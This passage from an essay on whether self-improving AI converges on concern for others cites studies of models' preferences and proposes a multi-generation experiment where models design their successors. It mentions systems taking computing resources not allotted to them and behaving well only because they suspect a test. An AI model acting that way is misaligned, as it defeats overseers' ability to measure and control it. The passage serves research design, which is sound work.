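A deeper problem is that language models learn from human writing, and developers then train them to behave in ways that customers and the public will accept. A new model may therefore be kinder than the last only because its developer got better at training kindness. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave twelve models choices between investments and found that all of them disliked risk, to a degree that varied by developer. They then fine-tuned an open model (trained it a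 little further) and could set its attitude to risk at almost exactly the level they wanted.

Neither o1's selfishness nor Claude Opus 4.6's cooperativeness shows how AI systems must behave, and a supporter of the hypothesis can fairly say that neither model had a chance to think over its own values and revise them. None of these studies follows a single system through many rounds of improvement that it chose for itself.

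### An experiment that would test it

Researchers could fine-tune many copies of one model to have different goals. Some copies would aim for results within a day and others within a century. Some would aim only to make a product in a simulated world, and others would also give some weight to the creatures living there. Each copy would then design its successor, choosing the training data, the rewards and any code changes. Each successor would do the same, for perhaps 20 generations, and every line of descent would have the same computing budget.

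At each generation, the researchers would measure ability, efficiency and total resource use separately. To measure patience, they could offer a system 100 hours of computing time today or 150 next week, then deliver whichever it chose. They would also record whether it took computing resources it had not been allotted. To measure concern for others, they would see how much of its budget it gave up to protect creatures that could never help or harm it.

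Suppose four lines begin by giving the creatures' welfare weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. Their final weights might look like this:

| Final weights | Most natural reading |
|---|---|
| 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 | The systems preserved their goals |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 | They converged on concern for others |
| 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1 | They converged on indifference |
| 0.5, 0, 0.9, 0.2 | Their goals drifted |

With only four lines, chance could produce any of these patterns, so the researchers would need dozens. They would also need a comparison group in which people chose every change solely to raise ability. If concern for the creatures rose equally in both groups, the systems' own choices would not be the cause.

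Even then, the second row could mislead. Fine-tuning may add only a thin layer of new goals over values the model learned from human writing, and later training could wear that layer away. All the lines would then drift back to the same human values, which would look just like the convergence Gawdat predicts. Repeating the experiment with a model trained on very different text, with little moral discussion, would help to tell the two apart.

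A patient system might also behave well because it suspected a test and wanted its line of successors to continue. To rule this out, the researchers would need something like Affonso's tenth round, a point at which the system had good reason to believe that its actions could no longer affect it or its successors.

This experiment would have to begin with small models in a sealed simulation, because running it with the most capable ones would create the very systems that worry people. A negative result would be inconclusive, since supporters could say that the systems never became intelligent enough. But if the weights stayed the same while ability rose a hundredfold, supporters would have to explain why concern for others should appear only beyond that point.
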